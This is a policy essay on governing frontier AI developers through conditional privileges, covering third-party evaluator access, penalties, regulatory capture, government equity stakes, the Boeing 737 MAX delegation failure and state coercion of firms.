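Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports and encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues. OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models may be the company's most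 capable.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worried its staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators and that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. He also considers Goodfire's role close to contract work, since the main audience for it is OpenAI's own researchers.

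Companies may delay findings as well as cut them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but an open-ended one could keep a warning from the public until after a launch. A fixed limit, perhaps 30 days, would prevent this.

Even an evaluator with good access may not be able to show the public its evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind METR's main conclusions about risk. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and the company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in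 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

A government that grants a privilege can improve on these terms by requiring the evaluator to send officials a complete report, even if the company removes parts of the public one. Transluce has a similar arrangement that doesn't involve the government, in which its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The government could also make the privilege depend on continued access. Evaluators now work inside these companies by invitation, and one that publishes a harsh report may worry that it won't be invited back. A company would be more reluctant to shut evaluators out if doing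 so also meant losing a lease on a gigawatt of power.

### Penalties that officials will use

Once an examiner finds a breach, officials need a proportionate penalty. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend a pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher penalties only if the firm keeps resisting. A government that grants privileges can take several steps before it has to drop a firm altogether.

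**Withheld payments.** Suppose officials award a start-up £2 million in computing time and cash, but hold back a quarter until an examiner confirms that the start-up has tested its model. If the test costs £50,000, skipping it would save that amount but risk losing £500,000, so it makes financial sense only if the start-up thinks its chance of being caught is below 10%.

**Suspension.** Officials can stop a company's computing jobs or leave it out of new contracts until it fixes the problem. Suspension suits breaches that a company can correct quickly, such as a late incident report. It puts little pressure on a company that has already trained its model.

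The CHIPS and Science Act lets the US government recover an entire subsidy if a semiconductor company breaks the limits on expanding in China. Repayment works best against large companies, since a start-up may have no money left to repay. A company can't return GPU hours it has used, so the agreement should state their value in money.

**Expiry dates.** A privilege can end automatically unless the company shows it has met its obligation. An expiry date penalizes delay, which the FDA's deadlines for confirmatory trials often failed to do. The date should fall soon after the obligation is due, and renewal should require new evidence, or officials may renew the privilege out of habit.

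Barring a company from contracts for years can be devastating, but officials rarely do it to a supplier they need, because the government would lose the product. In 2003, the US Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of documents from its rival Lockheed Martin. The Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new contracts for 20 months and took away seven rocket launches worth about $1 billion. It could do this because Lockheed also had a suitable rocket.

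When the government has no good substitute for a firm's product, the penalty it imposes is usually financial. Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air-defence missile, and the company that had bought the business involved agreed in 2025 to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations of cybersecurity failures. Raytheon's parent company takes in more than that in an hour. The Pentagon was very unlikely to stop buying Patriots over the allegations, and American purchasing rules let the head of an agency award a new contract even to a suspended company if there is a "compelling reason".

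An army that depends on one developer's model is in much the same position. It could still withhold a large part of each payment, or refuse to buy the developer's next product, while it keeps using the current model. The original contract has to allow the army to withhold payments.

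## When the bargain ends in capture or coercion

An army may forgive a supplier's broken promises because it can't replace the supplier. A firm can also try to make officials lenient by lobbying them, hiring them or controlling what they know, which may lead to capture. Political coercion is the opposite failure, in which a firm depends so heavily on the government that officials can make demands unrelated to safety.

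### Why firms ask for regulation

The best-known theory of capture comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, but most later work on capture refers to the article.

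Stigler asked why a powerful industry would want regulation rather than cash. American limits on oil imports cost the public about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the Treasury, but new refiners would have entered the business to claim a share. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to keep newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. Truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates, yet the number of licensed carriers had fallen for decades while freight grew.

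His statistical evidence was weaker. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, railways competed less with trucking, and the roads were better. The first two patterns suggest lobbying by farmers and railways, but the third is what we'd expect from a state simply protecting its roads.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that large developers would rather have a licence that few rivals can get than a subsidy open to everyone. But ProMarket (2021) notes that the theory is poor at explaining how regulation begins or ends, because industries have opposed so many new rules. Nor does it easily explain the 1978 law that ended the board's control over airline entry, which passed even though most of the large carriers opposed it.

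### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture too easily. For example, scholars have long cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to take the "railroad view of things". The letter shows only that Olney predicted capture.

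Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
3. evidence that the industry intended this and took action that plausibly caused a good part of the change

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to look at what Congress has written into law. This is harder for frontier AI because Congress has passed little legislation on it.

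Suppose a government leases a site to a developer on condition that officials can test its models for 30 days before release. The test would treat later events differently:

| What happens | Is it capture? |
|---|---|
| The developer makes far more money from the site than anyone expected | No, because the public still gets the testing it bargained for |
| The developer asks for a 20-day test, and officials agree because the last ten days have never revealed anything | No, because the shorter test protects the public equally well |
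| Officials stop testing because the legislature cut their budget | Only if the developer worked to bring about the cut |
| The developer lobbies for an exemption, and officials grant it although their tests were finding real dangers | Yes, if the lobbying helped cause the decision |

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or replaced. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken rules instead of using them against competitors. In their book's conclusion, they argue that the old view of firms obtaining barriers to entry is increasingly hard to reconcile with modern health, safety and environmental regulation.

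This high standard of proof will miss some real cases, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge, because companies rarely document an intention to harm the public. It suits a historian or a judge better than an official drafting a contract, who should guard against capture before anyone can prove it.

### Relying on the firm's information and staff

A regulator that can't evaluate a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. Frontier AI also has three features that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues make capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

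For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024 about how companies try to influence American AI policy. Most of the 17 interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each, were with academics and staff of think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were with a current and a former congressional staffer. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

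| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by arguing that regulation would help China win | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academics, often through funding | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The prestige of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

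One expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another said that debating technical details with an AI company was like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

The experts disagreed about how much the movement of people between government and industry already mattered. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and, by their account, lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI law that would have helped the company. Another expected companies to compete to hire whoever wrote the first American rules. As with the FDA's reviewers, a job offer alone doesn't show that a company got a favorable decision in return.

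Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that kept competitors out, which came up in only three interviews. The interviews are useful evidence of what informed people noticed, but the sample was small and the list may have prompted some answers. The counts can't show how much any channel changed policy.

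Public comments on proposed rules are easier to measure than private meetings. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments that American agencies received on 40 AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies therefore don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least in public, though those that can get private meetings have less need to.

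*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* mentions political donations and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. News articles are a good source of examples, but they can't reliably show how common capture is, because an official who turns a lobbyist down seldom makes the news.

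Governments can't prevent capture by avoiding the industry, since it employs most of the experts. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, describes the compromises. Officials can borrow company staff, but this creates another revolving door. They can let companies try products under supervision, but may end up giving the participants special treatment. Government testers are expensive, but they reduce the need for these compromises.

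### Rules that fit the largest firms

Large firms can absorb a fixed cost more easily than small ones. A safety duty that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion and 25% from one that earns $20 million. The R Street Institute describes how established companies can benefit from rules that raise their rivals' costs, sometimes with help from campaigners who sincerely want the rules. Incumbents can also influence technical standards, as China's AI champions do, or help choose who gets a model early, as American developers do under the "trusted partners" rule.

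So far, though, AI companies have more visibly tried to weaken rules than to use them against competitors. The AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and that fifteen months later the company was lobbying against a modest safety measure. Much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have applied only to the most advanced models, and the governor vetoed it. This looks more like corrosive capture than Stigler's kind, although opponents could honestly believe that the bill was bad for the public.

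One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That is probably right for frontier developers, but a $5 million test could put a start-up that builds small biology models out of business. Exempting all small firms would be risky, because some of those models could be dangerous. It would be better for the government to pay for the tests that small firms need.

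### When the government owns part of the firm

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it punishes the company. The Council on Foreign Relations counts $26.7 billion in investments across thirty deals that the US government has announced since January 2025. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government took temporary stakes in companies such as General Motors to stabilise the economy, but Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* describes the new stakes as a routine condition of federal support.

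On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign, citing his ties to Chinese companies. Two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of its shares for $8.9 billion, which came from grants the government had already awarded but not paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most questions. It also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it, according to Fortune (2026). The government therefore gained a reason to want Intel to succeed and lost a way to punish the company for breaking promises. The deal doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the pressure for it came mostly from the president.

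Revenue shares create a similar conflict. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip for a 25% share. Officials are supposed to refuse an export licence if the sale would endanger national security, but under these deals the government loses revenue each time they do.

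Frontier developers may be next. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies. In July, Altman was floating the idea of each leading AI company giving the government 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) suggests that not every developer was negotiating.

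Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest that a government stake would create for regulators. A 5% stake in a developer worth $500 billion would be worth $25 billion. If a failed safety test reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose $2.5 billion, 250 times the $10 million that Congress approved to expand the federal AI testing centre.

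Some evidence suggests that government ownership weakens enforcement. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public facilities broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. But governments owned those facilities outright, so a 5% stake might have much less effect.

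Officials can have personal stakes too. Fortune reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. It adds that nobody has alleged insider trading and that the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. The public can at least read Intel's shareholder disclosures, but Fortune found no public securities filings for the government's stakes in private companies.

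If a government wants the public to share in AI profits, it can tax them. A tax on all AI companies gives the Treasury much less reason to protect any one of them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let private engineers do some of its certification work, because it could never hire enough people to check every part of every aircraft. Since 2009, Boeing has been able to select its own employees to approve designs on the agency's behalf. This privilege saves Boeing a lot of time. In return, the company must protect those employees from pressure and tell the agency about safety problems.

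About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, while an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. For the 737 MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79.

#### What the regulator missed

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they could tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down by moving the tail. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

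Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Some Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this, but the company didn't tell the agency. The FAA's flight-test staff learned of the 2016 change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

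Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator sessions. Boeing later admitted that two of its own pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. Partly as a result, airline manuals didn't mention it.

On 29 October 2018, a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. That December, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency had warned pilots, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after many other countries had done so.

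#### What inquiries found and what changed

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee blamed faulty assumptions and secrecy at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on how to protect the rudder cables.

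In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who works on its behalf and let it fine companies whose managers pressure those employees. Manufacturers must now tell the agency about systems like MCAS. Before the FAA delegates work on certain critical features, it must also review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and began returning part of that job to Boeing only in September 2025. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month until October 2025. The limit was a well-designed penalty because it cost Boeing money without depriving airlines of the planes they already had.

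Prosecutors were more forgiving. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families, to avoid a criminal trial. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken that agreement, but it made another deal with the company, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

#### Was it capture?

American law requires the FAA to put safety first, so the public interest is fairly clear. The agency departed from that interest when managers overruled specialists without good reason and when it delegated work it no longer understood. Boeing pushed for some of this by lobbying for a law that expanded delegation. Trump signed the law in October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

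But a regulator that makes a bad decision because a company lied to it has been deceived, which is different from capture. Congress also wanted more delegation for its own reasons, including cost. The case looks like weak, corrosive capture that made the deception easier. The capture was weak because the public was still much safer with the FAA than without it. American airlines went nearly 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025.

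AI companies also do most of the safety testing of their own products. A government can reasonably leave routine tests to them, but it should run the tests for catastrophic dangers itself and let company testers report bad results to it directly. Whenever a developer makes a model much more capable, the government should reconsider what it has delegated. The FAA failed to do this when Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

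### When the government dominates the firm

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes a government that controls access to things companies can't do without, such as markets, money and information. Officials who control such a chokepoint can reward allies, punish opponents and write lasting rules. Well-connected companies may welcome this, because they can help shape decisions and keep competitors out. The government can therefore coerce some firms while favoured firms capture it.

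The essay applies this argument to the executive order of June 2026 on new AI models. The order did not define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners could have a model before everyone else. It directed agencies to design the scheme "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. The law firm A&O Shearman soon urged companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming partners.

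The argument's weak point is that insiders got little protection, because their position depended on officials' continued goodwill. Anthropic was about as much of an insider as a company could be, yet the government made it withdraw its best models ten days after the order.

Law firms have already faced this kind of pressure. In 2025, Trump issued orders against firms that had worked for his opponents or hired people he disliked, threatening their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Nine firms, including A&O Shearman, promised a total of $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported. The government used its control over access and contracts to get free work unrelated to the purpose of those controls.

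The word "safety" can hide coercion of this kind. In the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion*, Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues that AI safety is coming to mean state control of AI systems rather than protection of the public from harm. He says the government created a prisoner's dilemma for AI companies, in which each would prefer to keep its ethical limits if the others did too, but fears losing contracts to a rival that drops them. The Pentagon dispute fits this account well. He probably goes too far in applying it to safety work in general, since government testers also check whether AI systems would help with biological weapons, which threaten the public directly. China's security standard for chatbots is stronger evidence that "safety" can mean state control, because it treats political dissent as a safety risk.

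A simple check for coercion is to ask whether a demand would still make sense if the company's managers were friends of the government. A demand to fix a dangerous jailbreak would still make sense, but a demand to replace an outspoken chief executive usually wouldn't.

### Whether urgent risks need discretion

Officials can reasonably reply to these worries that someone has to be able to act on judgement. A new model might be able to break into the computer systems of thousands of hospitals, and a federal rule typically takes more than a year to write. Any threshold that a legislature sets today may be obsolete after the next release. Publishing the exact reason for an intervention could also show attackers where to look.

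This is a strong argument for giving officials emergency powers, but they may not use them well. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX in December 2018, when its own analysts were predicting more crashes.

Unpredictable interventions also make the government's offers less valuable. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes American AI policy as a series of company-by-company interventions with few published standards. It also reports that a federal programme promises chosen companies faster export licences and help with credit if they sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said the sudden ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models had made the programme's strategy irrelevant.

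A short emergency pause on releases would be a compromise, and American financial regulation offers a precedent. The Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading in a company's shares without a hearing, but for no more than ten business days at a time.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

When officials can choose a firm without open competition, they may choose friends. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2023) studied a Hungarian reform that let agencies avoid open auctions for smaller contracts. The agencies paid higher prices and hired less productive contractors. But *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that discretion in Italy made repeat winners more common without making the work worse. Discretion therefore seems most harmful where institutions are weak. Governments should award AI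 sites and computing time by competition, but only among firms that have already met the safety requirements. Otherwise, the least careful firm could win by offering the most money.

*Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (Bauhr et al., 2020) examined more than 3.5 million government contracts in Europe. Fewer contests had only one bidder when agencies published more information before bidding. Information published afterwards made less difference. The study can't fully separate the effect of transparency from that of other features of well-run agencies, but publishing the terms of a bargain early costs little.

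Having several suppliers helps a government punish a careless one, but it also makes coercion easier, as the Pentagon dispute showed. The government should therefore set the same safety duties for all its suppliers, preferably by law, so that it can't play them off against each other.

Courts are the main protection against coercion. Four of the law firms that Trump targeted with executive orders sued, and district judges struck down all four orders. The Supreme Court has also limited the conditions the government can attach to funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it rejected a requirement that American groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. A court could use similar reasoning to allow a data-centre lease to require model testing but forbid a condition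 on the company's political speech. But courts are slow, and they often defer to the government on national security.

Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed "sunset" laws, which would close many public agencies unless legislators renewed them. Legislators renewed most of the important agencies, and several states later abandoned the process. Congress has likewise kept extending the nuclear industry's liability cap. An expiry date on a firm's privileges does little against capture if the captured officials decide on the renewal, so it should come with an outside review of whether the firm met its duties.

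The best evidence for independent examiners comes from the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported pollution much more honestly when factories no longer chose or paid them. Under Boeing's arrangement with the FAA, by contrast, the people checking the aircraft worked for Boeing. Governments can also pressure examiners, so examiners need protection from dismissal over an inconvenient result.

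In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest going further by giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. The group could object when officials are too lenient with a developer and expose official demands unrelated to safety. A company could try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want several groups to compete for the role. For AI, the members would need security clearances and strict confidentiality rules, but admitting a few cleared outsiders seems a small risk compared with letting a developer and a government department settle everything in private.
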